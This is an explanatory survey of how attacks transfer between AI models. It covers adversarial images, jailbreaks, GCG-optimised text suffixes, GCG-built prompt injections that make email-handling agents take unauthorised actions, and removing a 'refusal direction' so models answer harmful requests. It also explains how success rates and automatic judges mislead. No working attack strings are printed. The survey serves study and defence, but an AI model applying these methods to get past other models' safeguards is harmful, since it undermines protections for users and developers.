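# Transfer of failure-finding strategies between AI models and domains

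## What can carry over from one model to another, and how it is measured

In AI testing, transfer means that something testers developed on one model, the source model, also works on another, the target model. Every release raises the question of what transfers. Suppose a tester has spent three months learning to break a company's chatbot, and the company then releases a successor. The tester has a folder of prompts that worked on the old model, a good idea of which tricks it was weak against, perhaps a program that writes new attacks, and a routine for finding weaknesses from scratch. Some of this may be useless on the new model. What still works determines how much work the tester has to repeat and whether general tools for finding failures are worth building.

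### Models, attacks and access

Most of the research concerns image classifiers and language models. An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". A language model takes text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes how likely each possible next token is. It builds an answer one token at a time. Both are neural networks, which are made of layers of arithmetic. Training sets the adjustable numbers in these layers, called weights. Each layer encodes the input as a list of numbers, called a representation.

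After its initial training, a language model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. This often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rewards the better ones, and training adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. Reinforcement learning can also train one model to attack others.

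Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its failures. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. A prompt injection is text that makes a model disobey its rightful instructions, placed in material the model reads or in a lower-priority message. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a hidden sentence instructing the model to do something else. The older counterpart for image classifiers is the adversarial example, a picture with changes so small that people may not notice them but that still change the classifier's label.

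The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can calculate which changes to the input will push the output toward an error. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the replies, as is usual for outsiders attacking a commercial model. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Through transfer, an attacker can use white-box methods to build an attack on a model that anyone may download, then try it on a closed model.

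### Four things that can transfer

The most specific thing that can carry over is an attack input, meaning one finished prompt, suffix or image. *JailBound* (2026) tested this by developing attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, and trying them on other developers' models with no further tuning. About 21% of the attacks succeeded on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A tactic is a more general, reusable way of attacking, such as role-play, that an attacker can word in any number of ways. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) presents an algorithm that tries known tactics on a stand-in model, learns which work best, and uses that knowledge on the real target. The learned preference among tactics transferred well from smaller to larger models of the same family, and also between some models from different companies.

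A trained attacker is a model that has learned, usually by reinforcement learning, to write attack inputs against other models. It can produce a new attack for every request, so its success on a target does not depend on any one prompt.

The fourth thing that can carry over is the search method, which testers run afresh on each target without reusing anything found on the source model. Its success is harder to interpret because, if the same search breaks two models, both have a weakness it can find, but the weaknesses may differ. An automated auditor, an AI system that investigates another model for failures nobody has specified in advance, may use all four.

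Glitch tokens, a harmless oddity of language models, show how far apart these levels can be. Developers fix a model's vocabulary of tokens before training it, often using different text from the training data. Some tokens then hardly ever appear in training, and the model cannot handle them. When told to repeat one, it may output something unrelated. The most famous example is SolidGoldMagikarp. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) confirmed it as a glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2, two independent models that use the vocabulary of the older GPT-2, but their test did not confirm it in GPT-2 itself. Llama 2 and Gemma, which have other vocabularies, had their own glitch tokens. Even models with the same vocabulary may share only some of their glitch tokens. According to *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 shared 65% of theirs, while Llama 2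 models of different sizes shared only about a third.

The attack input transfers poorly between models, but Land and Bartolo's search method transferred much better. It ranks tokens by how little their stored numbers appear to have changed in training, then tests the most suspicious 2% by prompting the model to repeat each one. A token counts as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1%. The method found glitch tokens in all 24 open models they listed, from 6 in Jamba to 3,161 in Gemma 2B. However, the ranking requires access to the model's weights, while trying a previously found token requires only a chat window.

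### How a target can be new

Even the smallest change, to a later version of the same model, can stop an attack from working, because developers keep strengthening safety training between releases (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). A model from another developer differs in its data and safety training, and often in the filters around it. *JailBound* lists filtering and other safeguards outside the model among the possible reasons for weak transfer to closed models, so the 21% on Claude may reflect those safeguards as well as the model itself.

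The target may also differ in architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, or in scale. Testers usually think of transfer from a small model they can run to a large one they cannot. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, tested the opposite direction, from models with as many as 72 billion weights to some with as few as 125 million. Their purpose was defensive. If a jailbreak written for a large model also tends to make a tiny one fail, the tiny one can serve as an alarm that takes little compute to run.

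Moving to another type of input is a bigger change. An attacker can alter a picture by a tiny amount in any direction, but text is made of separate tokens, and NIST notes that methods for images do not apply to it directly. The goal can also change, as when someone uses a strategy for extracting forbidden instructions to try to make a model leak private data. The environment can change too. A model that only chats gives an attacker fewer openings than the same model reading email and operating software over many steps.

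Real cases often combine several of these changes. If an attack fails on a larger model from another company inside a different product, the failure alone is not enough to identify which change was responsible. Transfer can also be confused with universality. A universal attack works on most requests of a given kind, but it may do so on only one model.

### What the measures count

The basic measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack achieves its goal. For jailbreaks, it is normally the share of harmful requests that the attack gets the model to answer, regardless of how many prompts each request took.

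In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests, an attack succeeds on 80 of them on the source model. The tester sends the same 100 attack inputs to the target model, where 30 succeed, 28 of which had also succeeded on the source. The tester also sends the target the bare requests with no attack, a step that is easy to forget, and the target complies with 20. The source had complied with none of the bare requests.

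| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the target | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Target success relative to source success | 30 ÷ 80 | 0.375 |
| Success on both models | 28 of 100 | 28% |
| Success on the target, given success on the source | 28 of 80 | 35% |
| Gain over no attack | 30% − 20% | 10 percentage points |

The 30% measures how vulnerable the target is to the attack. The ratio in the second row measures how much of the attack's success carried over to the target, and it can make attacks that were weak on the original model look strong. In tests by Xu and colleagues, one attack had an average ratio of 2.62 but succeeded on only 11% of attempts against the targets. The third row follows Cai and colleagues, who count a jailbreak as transferable only if it works on both models. The fourth follows *SEMA* (2026), on the reasoning that an attacker can test prompts on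 a cheap open model and send the target only those that worked. The two success rates alone don't determine this figure. With 80 and 30 successes, the overlap could be anywhere from 10 to 30 requests, so the conditional rate could be anywhere from 12.5% to 37.5%.

The last row changes the estimate most. The target would have answered 20 of the requests without the attack, so the attack added 10 points on the target, compared with 80 on the source. By this measure, one eighth of the effect carried over, rather than the three eighths implied by the ratio.

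A second, weak target complies with 60 of 100 bare requests and with 64 under attack. The attack adds only 4 points, although the target's 64% success rate and ratio of 0.8 look like nearly complete transfer. Even as a share of the 40 bare requests the target refused, the gain is 10%, less than the first target's 12.5% (10 of 80).

Published attack success rates can mislead if the model's compliance rate without an attack is not subtracted. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models, using 50 requests. With no attack, and with a language model as grader, the early chatbot Vicuna complied with 24% of requests and both Llama 2 and Qwen3 with 0%. An attack that optimises a suffix raised compliance by 28 points on Qwen3, to 28%, but by only 10 points on Vicuna, to 34%. The final rates alone make Vicuna appear slightly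 more affected. Translating the requests into little-used languages lowered Vicuna's compliance from 24% to 6%. These attacks ran directly on each model, but transferred attacks need the same subtraction.

A high baseline can also result from mislabeled requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier study in which models complied with 31% to 52% of "harmful" requests without any attack. Some of these requests were not harmful, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

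According to NIST, earlier research found that the two main factors behind transfer are the target's own vulnerability and the complexity of the model on which the attacker built the attack. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that how much a test can reveal depends on the gap between its success rates on unsafe and safe models. If an attack works 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on safe ones, a single failure raises the odds that the model is safe ninefold. If it works 90% of the time on both, neither a failure nor a success changes those odds. The same reasoning applies to transfer. When a target is vulnerable to almost any attack, successful transfer is poor evidence that it shares the source's particular weakness.

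### Repeated attempts

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a prompt that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p = 1%, this chance rises to about 60% after 90 attempts, with no improvement in the attack itself.

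Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for its rival. The first had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the second had one. When they put the bare requests to Llama 2 fifty times each, at a high randomness setting, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in another study had scored 88% on that model, with a somewhat different grader. Any baseline therefore needs as many attempts as the attack gets. In the invented case, if the 30 successes came from ten tries per request and the 20 from a single try, the extra tries alone might explain the 10-point gain.

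Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, give every jailbreak two scores, the average over ten responses, which they call its strength, and the best of the ten, which they call its success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule and counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, so the score falls as attempts increase. The best of many attempts is the useful measure for a defender worried about persistent attackers, while the average or the stricter rule is better for judging whether an attack works reliably. A source model's score under one rule is not directly comparable with a target model's score under another.

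### Errors of automatic judges

Researchers also have to decide whether each reply counts as a success, and when there are thousands of replies, they usually use a program. The crudest programs look for stock phrases of refusal and count every reply without one as a success. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the translation attack scored 96.0% across the three models under this rule, but 2.7% under the language-model grader. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies they reviewed, the model had just translated the request back into English.

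Better judges also make mistakes: some miss successful jailbreaks and others report false ones. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested several judges on 596 replies that people had labelled. A classifier built to judge jailbreaks identified 97% of the successful ones, but about one in six of its positive verdicts was wrong. Three general chat models used as judges mostly gave fewer false positives, but identified only 6% to 65% of the successful jailbreaks.

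A judge's errors vary from model to model, which can distort comparisons between source and target. The comparisons might hold if the errors were the same on every model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both truly fail half the time and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured failure rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This would happen if the judge caught 76% of real failures and wrongly flagged 16% of safe replies on the first system, but caught 90% of real failures and wrongly flagged 30% of safe replies on the second. A tester who used the first system as the source and the second as the target would wrongly report that the attack had become stronger after transfer.

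*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 replies. On plain requests with no attack, one widely used judge was right 45% of the time about Llama-3.1-8B and 58% about a larger Gemma model. The judge would do better on ordinary replies, because the collection holds only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, but these are the replies that make up a success rate. Repeated attempts increase the risk of error, since each further reply is another chance of a false alarm. In one comparison, the attack that relied on mass resampling ranked first on the raw scores and last once the scores were adjusted for the judge's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target model and each attack. For a claim about transfer, people would need to check samples of replies from both the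 source and the target.

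## Why adversarial images fool classifiers they were not made for

Researchers first noticed transfer in image classifiers, which are still the simplest place to study it. The attack is a small change to an image's pixel values, and it succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label, so no second model is needed to judge the output.

### Making an adversarial image

In training, a classifier's loss measures how far its output is from the correct label. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can do the same calculation for each pixel value in an image, then adjust the pixels to raise the loss. The resulting list of rates of change, one per pixel value, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.

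The simplest attack takes a single step along the gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wrote it as:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, J the loss and ∇ₓJ the gradient. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel value goes up or down by the same amount, ε. An imperceptible change, with ε equal to the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can store, was enough to change the label that Google's classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

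Such a small change can work because its effects add up over many pixels. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. If the image has n values and the weights have average size m, the attack shifts the sum by ε × m × n. With an ε of 0.01 and an average weight of 0.1, the shift is about 0.8 for a 784-pixel drawing and about 150 for a colour photograph with 150,528 values. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum much less because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

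The formula requires the model's weights, which an outsider usually doesn't have. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, avoided the need for them by training a substitute, a source model that imitates the target. They used the target to label a small set of images and trained the substitute on those labels. They then shifted the images in directions that changed the substitute's output, labeled the new images with the target, and trained the substitute again. After several rounds, they used the substitute's gradients to make adversarial images and sent those to the target.

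A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84% of these images. With simpler substitutes, the rates were 96% for a classifier hosted by Amazon and 89% for one hosted by Google. The researchers had created all three classifiers through their own accounts, so none was a product in public use. The method also makes transfer more likely, because the substitute is trained on the target's outputs.

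### Early tests on independently trained models

Transfer also occurs between models trained independently. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They worked with MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images in half, trained small networks on each half, and searched for the smallest change to each test image that would make a network mislabel it. They then tested the other networks on the altered images.

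Networks trained on one half of the training data mislabelled only 5% to 8% of the adversarial images made for networks trained on the other half, compared with 2% to 3% of images with random noise of the same size. Enlarging the changes by about two thirds in the same direction raised the rates to between 22% and 50%, while the rate for noise stayed below 3%. Two networks with different layer sizes but the same training half mislabelled 96% and 98% of each other's enlarged examples. In this small test, sharing training data mattered more for transfer than sharing a design.

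Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the test to other kinds of classifier. They divided MNIST training images into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each kind on each set. More than 94% of adversarial images transferred between logistic regression models, which are nearly linear, and at least 49% transferred between neural networks. These rates are much higher than the 5% to 8% found in 2013, but the attack was much stronger, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) instead of looking for the smallest change that worked.

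Adversarial images transferred unevenly between different kinds of model. A decision tree mislabelled between 47% and 89% of them, depending on which model they were made for, while a neural network mislabelled at most 38%.

### Shared directions and overlapping regions

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial images transfer between models because of the direction in which the images are changed. Models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights, so a direction that raises the loss of one tends to raise the loss of the other. A figure in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions that were trained to tell 3s from 7s on different subsets of MNIST and ended up with similar-looking weights and similar-looking adversarial images. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial images sit in tiny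 pockets scattered among the normal ones. That makes transfer hard to explain, because two models would need to have their pockets in the same places.

If deep networks behave much like linear classifiers, the two should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial images of digits using a deep network and showed them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 85% of the time. The figure was only 54% for a third model designed to be strongly non-linear. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer but did not explain all of it.

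Later measurements count against the claim that networks are close to linear around an image. A network built from common types of layer divides its inputs into many regions and is exactly linear within each. The linear explanation predicts that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. These results undermine the linear explanation for why adversarial images exist, but two models could still share the harmful directions.

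In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how many such directions there are. If a step along the gradient raises the loss by four times the amount needed to change the label, then an equal step in any direction with at least a quarter of that effect will also change the label, and 16 such directions can be at right angles to one another. In general, if a fraction α of the full effect is enough, the number of directions is 1/α², rounded down and capped at the number of pixels.

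On two MNIST networks, this construction produced an average of 44 independent directions that fooled the source, 25 of which also fooled the target. Random combinations of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. These directions span an "adversarial subspace", and the more dimensions two models' subspaces have, the more likely they are to overlap. The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, with 15 directions fooling the source and about 2 of those also fooling the target.

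They also measured the distance to the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one label to another. In the adversarial direction, an MNIST image had to move 1.64 units on average to cross the source's boundary, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 units from there. The attack moved images by 5 units, far enough to cross both. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training data, widened the gap between the boundaries to only 0.63 units.

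These distances also help explain the 2013 results. In the same units, the smallest changes Szegedy and colleagues found measure about 1.7, barely enough to cross the source model's boundary, and their enlarged changes measure 2.8.

Two accurate models can both be vulnerable to adversarial images without being fooled by the same ones. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by building a variant of MNIST to compare a linear model with a quadratic one, which also uses products of pixel values. Both models were accurate and easy to attack directly, but adversarial images did not transfer between them.

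### Fragile features that really do predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced the overlap between two models' regions to the data. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so it tends to point to the correct label. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A feature that is useful but not robust helps a classifier on ordinary images, but a tiny change to an image can make it point to the wrong label.

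Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a new class at random and altered the image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then labelled the image with the new class, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might carry the label "cat". A new classifier trained from scratch on these seemingly mislabelled images reached good accuracy on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

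If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first classifier's weights, the new one could have learned to spot those quirks, but they would not have helped it recognise an unaltered cat. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that real cats also have and people do not notice. One objection is that the altered images may also have come to look very slightly like cats in ways a person could see. In a second version, the researchers changed the labels by a fixed rule, so that all dogs became cats, for example. This made the visible features point consistently to the wrong class, and the fragile features had to compete with them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that classifiers still learned the fragile features.

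Two classifiers trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same fragile features, and an alteration that reverses one of those shared features will mislead both.

This explanation is incomplete, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, because other researchers have built adversarial images that do not use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. There is little reason to expect an attack that exploits such a bug to transfer.

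### Gradient size, alignment and variability

The gradients themselves give a more direct account of how much an attack will transfer. If an attacker moves an image a short distance ε along the source's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately:

ε × ‖g‖ × cos φ

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient, and φ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The length measures how sensitive the target is to small changes. That sensitivity corresponds to the target's own vulnerability, which NIST lists as one of the two main factors behind transfer.

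The cosine between the two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At 0.25, the attacker needs a step about four times as long as someone who knows the target's weights. This is still well above chance, since two random directions among 784 pixels typically have a cosine of only about 0.04. Papernot and colleagues found that their substitutes' gradients correlated with those of the targets, and offered this as an intuition for why the attack worked.

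The formula holds only for short steps. Over longer distances, transfer also depends on how much the source's gradient varies from point to point. If it varies a lot, an attack that follows it closely will take many turns that are specific to the source. This may be why NIST's other main factor is the complexity of the source model.

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this explanation. They made adversarial images on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and tested them on other networks. Images made with a single large step fooled ResNet-50 49% of the time and VGG-16, an older network, 55% of the time. Images made with ten smaller steps, with the gradient recomputed at each one, fooled ResNet-50 almost 100% of the time but VGG-16 only 37% of the time. Adding momentum, which carries part of each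 step into the next and so smooths the path, raised the rate on VGG-16 to 58% without lowering the rate on ResNet-50.

### What the explanations predict for different training data

The three explanations are compatible. If two models rely on the same fragile feature, their gradients tend to point the same way, so the same change is likely to carry an image across both models' decision boundaries.

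All three explanations suggest that adversarial images should still transfer between models trained on different samples of the same kind of data, but less often, as happened on MNIST. Under the linear explanation, they should also transfer more often between simple models than between complex ones, because simple models have less freedom to differ. The transfer rates for logistic regression (above 94%) and neural networks (as low as 49%) are consistent with this.

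The predictions differ more when the data come from different sources, such as two sets of photographs taken with different cameras. Under the feature account, transfer should depend on whether the same fragile patterns predict the label in both sets. The boundary and gradient accounts require measurements of the two models, but they can cover cases that the data alone would not reveal. For example, linear and quadratic models trained on the same MNIST variant, built by Tramèr and colleagues, did not share adversarial images.

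### How well image attacks transfer now

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks, sorted them into six families and compared them under the same conditions. They used 1,000 photographs and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, sixteen times the change in the GoogLeNet example. The targets included four convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

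The table gives the attack with the highest overall average in each family. The attack success rate here is the share of adversarial images that the target mislabels. None of these attacks used the four transformers as source models. DiffPure is a defence that tries to clean an image before classifying it.

| Family | What it does | Best attack | Average success on four transformers | Success against DiffPure |
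|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Takes gradient steps with momentum | MI-FGSM | 22.8% | 13.3% |
| Input transformation | Calculates gradients on altered versions of the image | OPS | 94.8% | 88.9% |
| Model-related | Changes the source model or its gradient calculation | DRA | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| Gradient-based | Makes the gradient steadier | MEF | 81.6% | 44.3% |
| Generation-based | Trains a network to produce the changes | LTP | 78.9% | 26.0% |
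| Advanced objective | Disrupts internal features as well as the label | BFA | 73.5% | 26.0% |
| Ensemble | Attacks several source models at once | MBA | 71.0% | 24.8% |

Input transformation shows the largest gain, but Wang and colleagues warn against ranking the families because an attacker can combine methods from several. The choice of method within a family also matters. Among input transformations, average success on the transformers ranged from 18.5%, below the baseline, to 94.8%.

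Architecture still makes a difference, especially for weaker attacks. Images made on ResNet-50 with the baseline attack fooled the other three convolutional networks 50% of the time on average, but the transformers only 23% of the time. With the stronger OPS attack, the gap nearly disappeared (99% and 95%). Much of the apparent barrier between architectures was therefore due to weak attacks.

Making the target choose a particular wrong label is much harder. One attack designed to do this succeeded on every image against ResNet-50, but on only 6% against VGG-16 and 1% against a standard vision transformer. L2T, a method developed to cause any error, had the best results, reaching 81% against VGG-16 and 42% against the transformer. Nearly all targeted attacks scored close to zero against most of the defences.

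### How unequal tests exaggerated progress

Several newer attacks had seemed to be advances because their developers compared them with weak attacks. In the common test, an older gradient-based method, VMI-FGSM, averaged 52.7%, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Some developers of input-transformation attacks had compared them only with gradient-based attacks, which generally transfer less well.

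Other differences are easier to miss. Some researchers test images with fractional pixel values that an ordinary image file cannot store, so the attack might weaken once someone saves the image. Others use old versions of the ResNet weights, which are easier to fool than the current ones. Many recent attacks, including OPS, also average the gradient over many altered copies of the image at each step, so they need far more computation than the methods they beat.

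The benchmark's overall averages overstate transfer because they include the source model, on which nearly every attack succeeds. Excluding source models lowers the average from 27.7% to 21.7% for the plain ten-step attack, and from 66.8% to 52.2% for the basic ensemble attack, which has four source models.

A target model's baseline error can also make transfer look higher than it is. An adversarially trained target mislabelled about 40% of the images under almost every attack, including attacks that barely affected other models. It probably mislabels most of these images even without an attack, so the 40% is weak evidence of transfer.

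### Weak transfer between two driving models

Even closely related models do not always share adversarial images. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) attacked neural networks that turn camera images into steering and acceleration commands. Two of these, CILR and CILRS, were trained on the same ten hours of simulated driving, and the main difference between them was that CILRS also had a component for predicting speed. For each video clip, the researchers looked for a single pattern of pixel changes that would push the car off course in every frame.

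Attacking each model directly moved the steering command by an average of 29° on CILRS and 26° on CILR. When patterns made on CILRS were applied to CILR, UniAda did better than two rival attacks in most clips, but all three transferred weakly.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how closely such attacks fit the internal structure of the source model. The small size of the change may also have contributed, since they allowed only 2 of 255 levels per pixel value in the simulated clips, an eighth of what the benchmark allows. Their attack also refined each pattern over 250 passes through the clip, with no step designed to make it transfer, and the plain ten-step attack on ResNet-50 shows that such refinement can easily overfit the source. The study did not vary these conditions separately, so it is unclear whether CILR and CILRS share few weaknesses or whether a larger, less specialised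 change would have fooled both.

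## Optimised text suffixes and the refusal direction

Early automatic attacks on chat models were unreliable, partly because text, unlike an image, cannot be changed in tiny steps. People then wrote most jailbreaks by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a search that worked reliably on small open models. Some of the attacks it found also worked on commercial models.

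### What the search optimises

The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short string of tokens that usually looks like gibberish. It searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request and restating it. A model that starts this way tends to continue, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

If x is the request with its suffix and t is the compliant opening, the loss is:

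L = −log p(t | x)

A suffix that raises the probability of the opening from one in a million to one in ten lowers the loss from 13.8 to 2.3. Zou and colleagues targeted the opening because a harmful request has many possible answers, and a search for one exact answer would fit only that request. Targeting only the first word would be too loose, because the suffix might get the model to agree to something else. The search, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to pick out promising token swaps, tries a sample of them and keeps the best.

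A suffix optimised for one request on one model may depend on quirks of both. Zou and colleagues therefore added up the losses for 25 requests and several models, and searched for one suffix that lowered the total. This favours a suffix that works across many requests (a universal attack) and transfers to other models. They optimised on two sizes of Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's replies, and in one run also on two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model.

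### The first transfer results

The table gives the share of 388 new requests that each commercial model answered. PaLM 2 was a Google model.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
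| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

These figures made the attack famous, but the highest ones come from repeated attempts. The last row counts an attack as successful if any of the four suffixes worked, and PaLM 2 also generated eight answers to each prompt. Adding Guanaco greatly increased the success rate against Claude 1 but not against GPT-4.

Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, Vicuna worked much like the substitutes that Papernot and colleagues trained to imitate image classifiers. Long searches also overfitted to the source models, as they did with images. In one run, the success rate on the commercial models rose during the first half and then fell, while the loss on the source models levelled off.

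### The dispute over universality

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested GCG suffixes on 13 open models. They made three suffixes for each set of source models, judged the responses with a trained classifier, and subtracted each model's compliance without an attack from its compliance with one.

Six of the models, from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, were trained with preference optimisation, which favours replies that people or a scoring system prefer. The others were only trained to imitate example replies. Suffixes optimised on the source models that Zou and colleagues had used produced an average gain of zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling. The suffixes did transfer to MPT-7B, and those optimised on Vicuna alone transferred to Guanaco-7B. Both of these models had only been trained to imitate examples.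 The suffixes failed on OpenChat-3.5, which also had no preference optimisation for safety.

The suffixes transferred poorly partly because they often failed on their own source models. Those made on Llama-2-13B raised its compliance by only 4 percentage points on average, so there was little effect to transfer. They did not work on the 7B version either.

In the most informative comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B to imitate the replies of the official chat version, which was built on the same base. On five sets of harmful requests with no attack added, the copy gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time and the official model never did. Yet suffixes optimised directly on the copy quickly overcame its refusals, while the official model mostly resisted such attacks. The copy had learned to refuse harmful requests when no attack was added, but not to resist attacks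 as well as the original did.

Meade and colleagues also reproduced some of the earlier results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They argued that most GCG runs fail to produce a suffix that works on most other models, at least within the 24 hours they allowed for each search, but they did not deny that transferable suffixes exist. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), drops "universal" from the title and concludes that suffixes are "not consistently transferable".

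### Later results

Later tests mostly support this narrower conclusion. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), suffixes made on Llama 2 succeeded on 15.5% of attempts against GPT-3.5 and 17% against GPT-4, but only 9% against Llama 2 itself. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar gap in resistance to direct attacks, which succeeded on 5% of requests for Llama-3-8B and 77% for Mistral. *SlotGCG* (2026), whose method also chooses where in the prompt to insert the tokens, is an exception. Its transfer rates on the original 388 requests match or exceed those of the 2023 suffixes.

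The most recent test on commercial models concerns prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used GCG to optimise the text around a malicious instruction hidden in material such as an email. The target model operated simulated email, banking and other software, and an attack succeeded only if the model carried out the unauthorised action. A program could check this directly, avoiding the errors of automatic judges.

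They optimised the strings on Qwen3-4B and kept only cases with some success on that model. Strings made for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B. Strings optimised over many tasks succeeded less often on Qwen3-4B (47.5%) but more often on Qwen3-32B (36.0%), which fits Zou and colleagues' reasons for using several prompts. On other developers' models, the highest rate was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both kinds of string succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

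### The refusal direction

To explain why some suffixes transfer and others do not, researchers have looked at how they change a model's representations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave 13 open chat models a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They averaged the representations of each set and subtracted one average from the other:

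r = mean(a for harmful requests) − mean(a for harmless requests)

Here a is the representation of a token at the end of the prompt, at one layer, and the result r is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues calculated r at many layers and token positions and chose the version that best controlled refusals.

Removing this direction from a model's representations made the model answer many harmful requests it had previously refused, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore influences refusals, although it may represent something broader, such as danger.

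Arditi and colleagues also studied one optimised suffix on a small Qwen model. Adding it to harmful requests reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length did not. The suffix also changed the model's attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens into later ones. Several attention components that normally drew on the harmful request now drew mostly on the suffix.

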